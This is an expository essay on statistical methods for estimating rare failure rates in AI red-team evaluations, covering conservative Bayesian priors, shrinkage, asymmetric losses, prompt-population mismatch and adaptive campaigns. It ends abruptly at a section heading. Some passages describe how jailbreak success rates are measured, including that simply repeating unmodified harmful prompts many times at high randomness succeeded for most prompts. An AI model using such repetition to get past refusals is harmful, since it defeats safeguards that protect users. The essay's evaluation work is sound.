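Benchmarks are a closer match to the nuclear population. Ergun and colleagues build a weak prior from public evaluation counts, treating a new benchmark as one more member of a family. The approach needs past evaluations that resemble the new one, and success rates on ordinary benchmarks are weak evidence of how often a system helps with weapons.

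### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Under a uniform prior on the failure rate, after *n* trials without a failure, the probability that the next *m* trials will also have no failures is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 600 trials without a failure, the chance of another 600 is about one half, and the chance of another million is 0.06%.

Software engineers met this problem in aircraft and reactor control. Aviation regulators use a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites Butler and Finelli (1993) for the conclusion that demonstrating such reliability is often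 infeasible, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) for the view that Bayesian inference can help because the prior can include evidence about the design and its development. The case for reliability then depends on the prior, which must already put most of its weight on very low failure rates.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked in *Driving to Safety* how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate takes about 275 million miles without a death, which a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also uses self-driving cars as its example, and argues for combining road tests with evidence from design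 and verification. It does this with conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less than a full prior.

### Taking the worst prior that fits the evidence

Many assessors could defend one or two statements about a failure rate, such as "there is an even chance that the rate is at most 0.1%", but few can defend a complete probability distribution over it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only those one or two statements. It then uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable answer.

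Suppose the evaluator wants to claim that the failure rate is at most *b*, and the only prior statement is a probability *θ* that it is at most some lower rate *ε*. The worst prior puts all of *θ* exactly at *ε*, where a good system is most likely to have failed by now. It puts the rest just above *b*, where an unacceptable system is most likely to have survived. After *n* clean trials, the evaluator's confidence in the claim is then at least

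*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

With *θ* = 90%, *ε* = 0.1% and *b* = 1%, 50 clean trials raise the guaranteed confidence from 90% to 93%, and 600 raise it above 99.9%. The next table gives the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%.

| The only prior statement | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% sure the rate is at most 0.1% | 83 |
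| 50% sure the rate is at most 0.1% | 326 |
| 10% sure the rate is at most 0.1% | 569 |
| 50% sure the rate is at most 0.5% | 585 |
| 50% sure the rate is at most 1% | No number is enough |

For comparison, the exact confidence bound needs 299 tests without a failure. In the last row, the worst prior puts half its weight at 1% and half just above it. No test can distinguish those two rates, so the confidence stays at 50% however many tests pass. The evaluator needs some reason to believe the failure rate could be well below the target, not just that it could meet it.

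Salako and Muhammad derive the lowest probability that software will handle a given number of further demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failure. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without failure give 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be free of failures. When they fix only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to failure rates below one in a million and below one in 10,000, and let the rest of the prior vary, the requirement rises to 46,861 demands. By their formula, the worst prior in this case puts 99.99% of its weight on a failure rate of about 0.024%, which is low enough that the software might pass the test but high enough that it might fail during the next 46 demands.

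The tenfold gap comes entirely from the shape of the uniform prior between the points that the assessor specified. Most assessors who choose that prior for convenience have no evidence for its shape. However, both analyses start from a 99.99% belief that the rate is above one in 10,000, which would be strange for carefully engineered safety software. The example shows how much an unexamined prior can contribute to the result, but the two methods won't differ by a factor of ten in general.

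How conservative a prior is also depends on the claim being made. With a uniform prior, the same 4,602 failure-free demands give 90% confidence that the next 500 will be failure-free and 82% confidence that the next 1,000 will be. The conservative method needs 49,322 failure-free demands to support the first claim at 90% confidence and 51,882 to support the second at 82%, because each claim has its own worst-case prior.

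#### After a failure

The conservative method gives much more pessimistic results once a failure occurs. If the evaluator states only that the rate is probably below 0.1%, the worst prior can put all of that probability at a rate of zero. A single failure rules out a rate of zero, so the guaranteed confidence falls to nothing, however many other trials succeed. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result accurately reflects how little the evaluator has claimed. To avoid it, they propose that the evaluator also state that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

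Even that remedy does little in the running example. Suppose the evaluator assigns a 50% probability to the overall rate being between 0.01% and 0.1%, specifies nothing else about the prior, and then sees three failures in 600 trials. The guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most 1% is 0.04%, whereas a uniform prior gives 85%. Both figures are correct, but a lower bound of 0.04% is useless for a decision. Conservative inference suits acceptance tests, in which any failure stops the release, better than red-team samples, in which a few failures are normal.

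#### Doubts about independence

All these calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt that assumption as well. In their model, each trial fails with probability *x*, and a failure is followed by another with probability *λ*. If *λ* equals *x*, the trials are independent. If it is larger, failures come in runs with long clean stretches between them, and the probability of *n* clean trials is

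(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − *λ*)*x*/(1 − *x*)]<sup>*n*−1</sup>

If a system fails 1% of the time and trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 600 trials is 0.24%. At the same failure rate, that chance rises to 4.8% if half of all failures are immediately followed by another, and to 54% if nine in ten are. When failures cluster this strongly, a system that fails far too often could easily produce a clean test.

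The assessor states the probability that outcomes are positively correlated, and the method again finds the worst prior. In the extreme case, *λ* is 1 and 600 clean trials provide no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make assessments extremely optimistic. Their model describes failures that follow one another in time, so it fits an agent working through a sequence of tasks better than prompts sent in separate conversations.

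### Borrowing from an earlier version

The most specific prior information about a new model is often the test record of the previous one. Suppose the earlier version failed four times in 2,000 comparable trials, or 0.2%. An evaluator who adds those trials to the new ones assumes that both versions have the same failure rate. To relax that assumption, the evaluator can discount the old data, for example by counting each old trial as a quarter of a new one. The old data then count as one failure in 500 trials, which gives a Beta(1, 499) prior.

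A fixed discount does not depend on the results of the new test. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible method from toxicology, where researchers want to reuse data from earlier control groups so that they need fewer animals. The method mixes the informative prior with a vague one. The initial weight on the vague prior reflects how much researchers doubt the old data, and this weight rises after the test if the new results fit the old data badly.

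The table shows what happens after 50 trials of the new version when 80% of the initial weight is on the earlier version and 20% is on a uniform prior.

| Failures in 50 new trials | Weight on the earlier version afterwards | Estimated failure rate | Estimate from a uniform prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 0.19% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 94% | 0.56% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 60% | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 12% | 6.9% | 7.7% |

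Three failures are enough for the new data to outweigh the old. A test with no failures, however, can only increase the weight given to the earlier version's record. If the new version fails 2% of the time, ten times as often as its predecessor, it will still have no failures in 36% of 50-trial tests. The evaluator would then put nearly full weight on a record that no longer applies and report an estimate of 0.19%. The protection is therefore weakest when no failures are observed, which is also when borrowing from earlier data is most tempting. In simulations, Menssen and colleagues found that mixtures of this kind protected against drift between old and new controls "at least to some extent", and their best results depended on favourable conditions.

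The size of the discount should reflect how much versions usually differ. Menssen and colleagues estimate this from the spread among many historical control groups. Using a Beta(1, 499) prior means assuming that failure rates vary across versions around a mean of 0.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. One earlier version provides no evidence about that standard deviation, so an evaluator who has only one must choose it by judgement. The evaluator should use little or none of the old record if the developer has changed the safety training, the model's tools or the request filtering. A new judge or a new set of attack prompts can also make the old and new results incomparable, even when the model is unchanged.

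After patching a fault, a developer can discard the old test record and start a fresh test, or keep the record, including the failure, and assume that the patch changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad report that Littlewood and Wright (1997) found the second option more cautious. In the test that needed 4,602 failure-free demands, one failure raises the total to 9,229 under the uniform prior. The failure must have come within the first 4,602 demands, so at least 4,627 remain, which is more than a fresh test would require.

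### Should a prior be cautious or candid?

Statisticians disagree about which prior to use when there is no record to borrow from and nothing has failed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) framed the choice as between a conservative prior, which gives more weight to high rates for safety's sake, and a candid one, which represents what the analyst believes. They favoured informative priors. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) warned that priors with Beta parameters below 1 can overwhelm the data when there are no events, as the prior of strength 10 did at the start of this section, and recommended the uniform prior as the default.

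Two papers that staff of Canada's nuclear regulator filed together in a 2021 hearing on restarting reactors disagree in a similar way. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, defend the uniform prior, which gives a mean failure probability of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials without a failure. They object to the common practice of assuming that the next trial will fail, because it gives almost the same estimate for a record with no failures as for a record with one. Under the uniform prior, one failure doubles the estimate. They also point out that the shortest 95% intervals from this prior have exactly 95% coverage on average, and the smallest average length.

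Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, call the uniform prior overly conservative because it pulls the estimate towards one half. They consider the probability that a repeat of the same test would produce no more failures than the first, and estimate it by minimising the worst-case squared error. If the first test had no failures, this estimate approaches two thirds as the number of trials *n* grows. Setting the probability of no failures in the repeat, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, equal to 2/3 gives a failure rate *p* of about 1/(2.5*n*). For 50 trials without a failure, their estimate of the failure rate is 0.76%, compared with 1.9% from the uniform prior.

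The case for the uniform prior is partly circular, because it relies on the average coverage, which weights every rate from 0 to 100% equally, and whether that weighting suits rare failures is the point in dispute. But Quigley and Revie's estimate is not reliably accurate at low rates either. In their own comparison, for 50 trials and a true rate below 50%, its typical error is smaller than the raw failure rate's only if the true rate is between 0.55% and 28%. For rarer failures, an estimate of zero is closer on average.

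Whether to use prior information should depend on how the estimate will be used. If a bound has to hold whatever the true rate is, no prior can replace the exact limit of 5.8% for 50 trials without a failure. If a developer is dividing a safety budget among twelve kinds of harm, a prior that reflects what the developer actually expects is better, because inflated rates for categories with no failures draw money away from those that have failed. The prior has to be set before the results are known, since, as Quigley and Revie note, an expert who gives a prior after seeing the data has nothing left to update. An evaluator who recorded a Beta(1, 99) prior in advance could report its upper limit of 2.0% next to the 5.7% from a uniform prior, so that readers could see how much of the reassurance came from the test.

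## Why are simple models advised when data are scarce?

A Beta(1, 99) prior biases an estimate by pulling the observed rate towards 1%, whatever the true rate is, but it also makes the estimate vary less from one test to the next. Simple models are usually advised when data are scarce for the same reason, because we accept some bias to reduce this variation. For a single failure rate, we can work out exactly when the reduction in variation outweighs the added bias.

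### Squared bias plus variance

Let *T* be an estimate of a true rate *p*, and let *m* be the average of *T* over repeated tests of the same size. The error in one test, *T* − *p*, is the sum of *T* − *m* and *m* − *p*. Squaring that sum and averaging over tests, which E denotes, gives

E[(*T* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>] = E[(*T* − *m*)<sup>2</sup>] + (*m* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + 2(*m* − *p*) E[*T* − *m*]

The last term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. What remains is the variance plus the squared bias.

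Now suppose the evaluator moves the observed rate *p̂* a fraction *w* of the way towards a fixed value *c*, so that the estimate becomes (1 − *w*)*p̂* + *wc*. The observed rate has no bias, and its variance is *V* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The new estimate has a bias of *w*(*c* − *p*) and a variance of (1 − *w*)<sup>2</sup>*V*, so its mean squared error is

*w*<sup>2</sup>(*c* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *w*)<sup>2</sup>*V*

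Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best fraction:

*w*\* = *V* / [*V* + (*c* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>]

As *n* shrinks, the variance *V* grows but the distance between *c* and *p* stays the same, so the best *w* rises towards 1. The table shows this for *c* = 1%, with errors in squared percentage points.

| Trials | Error of the observed rate, if *p* = 4% | Best *w*, if *p* = 4% | Error at the best *w*, if *p* = 4% | Best *w*, if *p* = 2% |
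|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.4 | 81% | 7.3 | 95% |
| 50 | 7.7 | 46% | 4.1 | 80% |
| 200 | 1.9 | 18% | 1.6 | 49% |
| 600 | 0.64 | 7% | 0.60 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 0.077 | 0.8% | 0.076 | 4% |

The fraction *w* doesn't have to be exact, since any value below twice the best one still gives a smaller mean squared error than the observed rate. With 50 trials, an evaluator who skipped the test and wrote down 1% would have a smaller error by this measure than one who reported the observed rate, if the true rate was between 0.27% and 3.7%. With 600 trials, that range narrows to between 0.67% and 1.5%.

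Plotting the error against 1 − *w*, which measures how closely the estimate follows the data, produces the U-shaped curve found in many textbooks. For a true rate of 4% and 50 trials, the error is 9.0 when the estimate ignores the data, falls to a minimum of 4.1 when 1 − *w* is 54%, and rises to 7.7 when the estimate follows the data completely. With 600 trials, the minimum moves to 93% and the error barely rises after that, so a model that follows the data too closely for 50 trials can be about right for 600.

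The best *w* depends on the true rate, which the evaluator doesn't know. The evaluator can instead choose the *w* that minimises the average error across possible rates, weighted by a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior. The best *w* is then (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*), which is also the fraction of the distance from the observed rate to the prior mean that the posterior mean moves. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, this is 67% after 50 trials, 14% after 600 and 2% after 5,000.

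### Stein's result

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, considered *k* independent observations, each normally distributed around its own unknown mean with a variance of 1, and judged estimators by their total squared error. The obvious estimate of each mean is the observation itself. With one or two means, no other estimator does better for some true values without doing worse for others. With three or more, Stein constructed an estimator whose total error is smaller on average, whatever the true means are. It pulls every observation towards a point chosen in advance, by a fraction calculated from the data, and it works even if the means are unrelated.

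Noise makes the observations more spread out than the true means. The sum of the squared distances of the observations from the chosen point, *S*, exceeds the corresponding sum for the true means by about *k*. Stein's approximate correction for large *k* is to move each observation a fraction *k*/*S* of the way to the chosen point. This is the formula for *w*\* again, with *V* equal to 1 and the average squared distance estimated from all the observations together, because a single observation provides too little information to estimate it.

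Shrinkage reduces the total error but can make some individual estimates much worse. In Stein's illustration, all the means but one are at the chosen point. With 100 means and the exceptional one 10 units away, shrinkage cuts the total error from 100 to about 50 but raises the error for the exceptional mean from 1 to about 25. Stein warned that such an "extreme concentration of the error in one component may be intolerable." He added that there may be little or no improvement if the loss is the largest single error instead of the total.

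The effect occurs with normal measurements but not with failure counts. Gutmann (1982), in *Stein's Paradox is Impossible in Problems with Finite Sample Space*, proved that it cannot occur when each problem has finitely many possible outcomes, and a category with 50 trials has only 51. For example, if every true rate is zero, the observed rates are exactly right in every test, so an estimator that pulls them upwards must do worse. Shrinkage can still reduce the error over the range of rates that an evaluator finds plausible, as the table shows, but for binomial counts this benefit depends on assuming that range.

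### From neural networks to rules of thumb

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) brought the argument to machine learning in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. One method they studied was the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the outcome for an input by averaging the outcomes of the *k* most similar training examples. If *k* covers the whole training set, the prediction is the same for every input, so it hardly varies between training sets but misses all local differences. With a *k* of 1, the method copies the outcome of a single example, including its noise. On handwritten digits, they found the lowest error at an intermediate *k*.

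They concluded that a method that assumes almost nothing needs prohibitively large training sets for hard problems, and that the only way to reduce its variance is to build in assumptions that are probably wrong. Such assumptions may still be worth making because, as they pointed out, a model with a few parameters can outperform a flexible one on a fixed training set, even when the small model can't represent the true relationship. The advice to use simple models therefore doesn't depend on the true relationship being simple.

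Geman and colleagues also describe a case in which a flexible method worked well. Engineers at General Motors had data on 470 engine castings and 80 process variables, but no single variable was a good predictor of which castings would be scrapped. A decision-tree method, which splits the data repeatedly into smaller regions, found settings that cut the scrap rate by over 75%, with some modifications by the statistician. There were about as many castings as the 600 prompts in the running example, but three failures would provide very little information for choosing a tree's splits.

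In 2009, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton extended the argument to human judgement. They argued that simple rules that ignore some of the information can predict better from small samples than methods that weigh all of it, because simple rules require less estimation and so their predictions vary less. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) reviews this work and adds that the bias must have the right direction and size. The same condition follows from the formula for *w*\*. If the true rate is 4% and an evaluator with 50 trials pulls the estimate towards 20% instead of 1%, any *w* above about 6% makes the estimate less accurate on average.

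### What the decomposition covers

Geman and colleagues define the bias-variance decomposition for squared error, averaged over training sets of a fixed size drawn from the same distribution as the cases to be predicted. Outside those conditions, the model with the lowest mean squared error may be a poor choice.

Squared error penalizes an estimate that is two points too low as much as one that is two points too high. For a true rate of 4% and 50 trials, the estimate with the best *w* is too low in 86% of tests, whereas the observed rate is too low in 40%. The first estimate's smaller mean squared error doesn't help someone who mainly wants to avoid underestimating a danger, and it doesn't provide an upper confidence bound. Mean squared error also measures how the procedure performs on average over repeated samples, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether a particular test was misleading.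 If the system receives different inputs in use than in testing, the estimate has a further bias that more trials of the same kind won't reduce.

Other ways of scoring predictions don't split so neatly into bias and variance. In *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, a master's thesis on how textbooks teach the subject, Brady Neal (2019) notes that the number of wrong classifications is not a clean sum of the two.

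### The case against parsimony

Some statisticians reject the advice. Gelman (2004), in *Against parsimony*, wrote that he had never seen a good general justification for explaining phenomena with fewer parameters. He often uses simple models because they take less effort to fit and understand, but doesn't regard them as better. He took his motto from the statistician Radford Neal, who accepted that a simple model sometimes outperforms a complex one. When that happens, Radford Neal's approach is to find out what made the simple model work and build that into a different complex model.

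In experiments reported in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), Radford Neal got good results from large networks on small data sets. He used priors designed so that the model converges to a sensible limit as the network grows, and concluded that a Bayesian need not restrict a network's size to suit the size of the data set.

He mainly argues that a prior represents beliefs held before the data arrive, so it shouldn't depend on how much data is coming. In the comments on Gelman's *Against parsimony, again* (2005), he suggested that people confuse beliefs about the actual relationship with beliefs about the best predictor. The best predictor from limited data is probably simple, but Bayesian predictions average over many possible relationships, and an average of complicated curves can be much smoother than any of them. Similarly, the Beta(1, 99) prior's weight in the estimate falls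 from 67% to 2% as trials accumulate, although the prior itself stays the same.

Gelman argues that the advice seems to work because it suits particular methods. If an analyst picks the parameter values that best fit the data, extra parameters will fit noise (overfitting), and leaving parameters out is a reasonable defence. A hierarchical model, the kind that produces partial pooling, restrains the parameters without removing any. Given 100 possible predictors, Gelman would rather shrink the coefficients of all 100 than keep only the best five. He conceded in 2005 that keeping five might still work better in practice, because shrinkage methods were not fully developed.

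This view has drawn several replies, some from its own supporters. Gelman admits that analysts easily lose control of large models fitted to small data sets, and that in practice he starts with a simple model and adds to it as needed. In the comments on the 2004 post, Radford Neal accepted that a few data points may leave the posterior vague, but argued for getting more data rather than simplifying the model. Another commenter agreed, but replied that more data are sometimes impossible to get and that it is hard to draw conclusions from a very vague posterior. An evaluator with a release date may well be unable to get more data.

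Peter Grünwald, whose defence of simple models had started the 2005 discussion, raised a more technical problem. For some complex models and priors, the posterior converges on a wrong answer no matter how much data is collected, even though the prior gave some weight to answers close to the right one. A prior therefore has to be well chosen to control the fit. The choice is a serious concern for rare failures, where the weakest prior in the last section's table of clean categories gave the lowest upper limit.

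Gelman's (2010) objection to Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, was about social science. He argued that the principle can lead people to accept models without key features "that the data could actually provide information on." Three failures provide information on very few features. He has kept his general view, replying again in *Is there a balance to be struck between simple hierarchical models* (2024) that complex models are better.

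### Double descent

Large neural networks seem to contradict the U-shaped curve. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they named double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as in the textbook curve. The error peaks around the size at which the model can just fit every training example exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. They found this pattern in neural networks and in random forests, which combine many decision trees, and conjectured that it was fairly general.

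Brady Neal measured bias and variance directly and found that both can fall as a network gets wider. He also found signs of this in the 1992 experiments by Geman and colleagues, who had reported that variance rises with network size. Their own plots show variance falling among the larger networks, which they attributed to training problems. Neal criticises textbooks for treating the trade-off as a law. Squared bias and variance add up to the error, apart from noise in the outcomes, but this doesn't mean that one must rise when the other falls. Neal accepts that the trade-off appears in many methods, including nearest neighbours, smoothed curves and decision trees.

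A network with more parameters than training examples can fit those examples perfectly in many different ways, and training selects one of these fits. Neal cites earlier work by Neyshabur and colleagues, who inferred that something in training must limit the network's effective capacity. If so, training constrains a wide network in a way that its parameter count doesn't reflect.

A binomial model has no comparable mechanism. Suppose the evaluator in the running example adds parameters until each of the 600 prompts has its own rate. The best fit sets three rates to 100% and 597 to zero. It matches the data perfectly but can't predict the next prompt's outcome, because each parameter affects only its own trial. There is no reason to expect the error to fall a second time unless the evaluator connects the prompts, for example through features or a prior. Double-descent curves also track errors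 in predicting individual outcomes rather than errors in estimating the failure rate. A rule that never predicts failure would be right for 597 of the 600 prompts but give no useful estimate of that rate.

Neal reports falling variance with small training sets too, so sample size alone isn't the obstacle. The advice to prefer simple models here also doesn't apply to every problem. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025) cites protein folding and climate forecasting as successes for highly complex models, and concludes that such models are sometimes essential for scientific progress. But these successes are weak evidence about a model fitted to three failures with no informative inputs.

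### Removing parameters or adding priors

Advocates and critics of simple models disagree less than their slogans suggest. Grünwald agreed that averaging over a posterior usually predicts better than picking one simple model, and said he had never meant that the prior should change with the sample size. Gelman once wrote that he hated "Occam factors", the penalty that Bayesian model comparison automatically applies to a model that spreads its prior over many values the data rule out. According to *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the physicist David MacKay replied that Gelman actually agreed with him about Occam factors. A commenter on *Gelman Against Parsimony* explained that hierarchical models can use many parameters because they infer the effective number from the data.

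Both sides agree that scarce data require some constraint, but disagree about whether to impose it by removing parameters or by using priors. Fixing category A's failure rate at 1% removes its only parameter, so the estimate stays at 1% however many failures occur. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, the estimate is 2% after two failures in 50 trials and would be 3.9% after 200 failures in 5,000. With a much stronger prior and only 50 trials, the two approaches give almost the same estimate.

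## Does that advice hold for small red-team samples?

The case for accepting some bias to reduce variance assumes that squared error is a sensible way to score mistakes, that the test inputs come from the population of interest, and that the recorded failures are real. All three assumptions are doubtful in a small red-team sample, and changing the model's complexity helps with only part of the problem.

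### Squared error can favour an estimate of zero

Suppose an evaluator ignores the test and always reports that the system never fails. If the true rate is *p*, this estimate is wrong by exactly *p*, so its squared error is *p*<sup>2</sup>. The observed share of failures, *k*/*n*, has a mean squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The estimate of zero has the smaller error when

*p*<sup>2</sup> < *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

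Multiplying both sides by *n* and dividing by *p* gives *np* < 1 − *p*. The estimate "it never fails" therefore beats the observed share whenever the expected number of failures, *np*, is below 1 − *p*, which is just under one when failures are rare.

If the true rate is 0.1% and the test has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, then *np* is 0.52. An estimate of zero has a squared error of 0.010 squared percentage points, while the observed share has a mean squared error of 0.019. An evaluator who skipped the test and reported zero would therefore have about half the expected squared error of one who ran it and reported the observed share. For the running example's categories, with 50 prompts each, an estimate of zero has the lower error at any true rate below 1/51, or about 2%.

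An underestimate can be off by at most *p*, but an overestimate can be off by much more. In the 520-prompt test, 59% of samples contain no failures, so both estimates are zero. Another 31% contain one failure, and the observed share of 0.19% is then slightly closer to *p* than zero is. The remaining 10% contain two or more failures, which raise the observed share to at least 0.38%. The observed share does worse than zero only in these samples, but they account for more than half of its mean squared error.

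With a target of zero, the last section's formula for the best amount of shrinkage moves the observed failure rate 66% of the way toward zero, an estimate few evaluators would defend for a dangerous failure. A statistical model can therefore score better on squared error because it understates the danger.

### Losses that penalise underestimates

For rates this low, it is often more useful to ask by what factor an estimate is wrong. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that does this and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is. For a true rate *p* and an estimate *e*, it is

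*L*(*p*, *e*) = ∫<sub>*p*</sub><sup>*e*</sup> (*t* − *p*)(*t* + *ε*)<sup>−*α*</sup> d*t*

The factor (*t* + *ε*)<sup>−*α*</sup> is largest near zero, so errors toward zero are penalized more as *α* rises. The small constant *ε* keeps the loss finite when the estimate is exactly zero. Each loss is multiplied by *p*<sup>*α*−2</sup> before averaging over events of different rarity, so that a tenfold error counts nearly the same at one in a billion as at one in 100,000.

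The table gives the weighted loss for tenfold errors, with *ε* set to zero.

| *α* | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (half the squared error) | 0.41 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 (symmetric) | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito loss) | 6.70 | 1.40 |

Squared error penalizes the overestimate a hundred times as heavily as the underestimate. At *α* = 2, the penalty for the underestimate is nearly five times that for the overestimate.

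This reverses the ranking in the 520-prompt test. A third estimate, the posterior mean under a uniform prior, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), has a mean squared error of 0.056 squared percentage points, the worst of the three. Its average Itakura–Saito loss is 0.38, while the other two have infinite average loss because they can equal zero.

Parulekar and Liu found a reversal of this kind between real estimation methods. They estimated how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top choice, using three small transformers and eight input distributions. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their own method, a form of multilevel splitting, had lower squared error on a logarithmic scale than its strongest rival for all three models. With their loss at *α* = 1.5, it did better for two models and about as well for the third. At *α* = 2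 the rival did better, because it tends to overestimate and so avoids the heaviest penalties. They conclude that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable when auditing for catastrophic risks.

Their evidence comes from models with one to four layers, inputs of independent tokens, and single-token events. A red-team failure is usually a whole response or a series of actions, so the same method might not perform best there. The reference probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest events. At a probability of one in a billion, even 2<sup>32</sup> samples contain only about four events, which gives a relative error of about 48%. The conclusion that the ranking depends on the loss is more general, because it follows from the arithmetic in the table.

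An asymmetric loss of this family doesn't require an evaluator to inflate the estimate. The posterior mean minimizes the posterior expected loss for every *α*, so an evaluator with a definite prior would report the same number whatever the penalty. If a decision calls for caution, an upper limit expresses it more directly. *α* matters when comparing methods by their errors at given true rates, and it changes which biases are tolerable. Partial pooling raises the estimates for the ten clean categories, which adds little loss at *α* = 2 even if their true rates are lower. It also lowers the estimate for category A, which could add a lot.

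### Test prompts and real inputs

Reducing variance has limited value if the prompts come from the wrong population. Suppose the system fails on 0.5% of red-team prompts but real attackers succeed 1% of the time. If an evaluator estimates the attackers' success rate from the share of failures in 600 red-team prompts, the squared bias is 0.25 squared percentage points and the variance is 0.083, so the mismatch accounts for three-quarters of the mean squared error.

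Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate estimates a definite quantity only once the evaluator has specified a distribution of attack goals, a criterion for success and the conditions of the attack. They examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. Some under "Adult Content" ask for things like tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with the ten "Political Activities" prompts would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. The study that created the prompts had reported attack success rates above 80% in that category. Adding more prompts like these, or modelling the results better, would not make those success rates measure how often harmful behaviour occurs.

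Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. When compared by weighted word frequencies, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. When compared by a neural network's numerical representations of sentence meaning, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries, so agreement between them would be weak evidence about deployment.

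These results don't show that the benchmarks misrepresent attacks, because LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly records ordinary use, and prompts designed as attacks ought to look different. Kaur points out that a benchmark could be far from ordinary queries and close to real attack traffic, but knows of no large public collection of such traffic to compare it with. Kaur thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Similarity of wording is also only indirect evidence about failure rates, since similarly worded prompts can have very different chances of success.

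The share of deployed queries that resemble the test prompts can easily matter more to the estimate than the statistical model does. Suppose that one deployed query in 10,000 resembles the running example's attack prompts, and that no other queries cause failures. A failure rate of 0.5% on the attack prompts then means one failure per two million deployed queries. If the share is one in 100, the same rate means one failure per 20,000. The 600 results provide no evidence about which share is correct.

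A more complex model can help when the mix of categories is known. If half of real attacks fall in category A and the rest are spread evenly over the other eleven, separate category rates give an overall rate of 2.1%. The one-rate model gives 0.5% for any mix because it assumes that every category has the same failure rate. The 2.1% is very uncertain, since it depends mainly on two failures, but the 0.5% is more precise only because of an assumption that could be badly wrong. Neither model can account for kinds of attack missing from the 600 prompts.

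### Probes that depend on one another

Red-teamers learn during a campaign, so Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. A second campaign counts as an independent repeat only if it starts from the beginning with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

Suppose the 600 prompts in the running example came from six campaigns of 100, and all three failures came from one campaign whose operator found a weakness and reused it. Then one campaign out of six succeeded. The exact 95% interval for the chance that a campaign succeeds is 0.4% to 64%, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion about a model with more than one parameter.

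Adaptive probing also changes which parts of the system the evaluator tests. If the true failure rates were 4% in category A, 2% in B and zero elsewhere, and early failures led the evaluator to send 250 of the 600 prompts to A, the expected overall share of failures would be about 1.8% instead of 0.5%. The one-rate estimate would therefore more than triple even though the system was the same. Estimating a separate rate for each category would avoid most of this shift.

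Prompts written in advance can also depend on one another, because many test sets contain families made from the same template. Kaur uses a standard approximation for the effective sample size, *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*], where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 600 prompts carry about as much information as 176 independent ones. Kaur advises against putting this reduced number into an exact binomial interval and recommends fitting a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial. This adds a parameter to the one-rate model, but ignoring the dependence would make the interval too narrow.

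The number of attempts per prompt can also change the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method got 392 attempts at each prompt and the other got one. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 independent attempts. In their own experiment, repeating unmodified prompts 50 times at a highly random setting succeeded for 83% of prompts. The original study reported a similar rate, 88%, for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, although the two studies used different judges. If a statistical model treats these success rates as estimates of the same quantity, its results will include differences caused by the number of attempts.

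### When the judge makes mistakes

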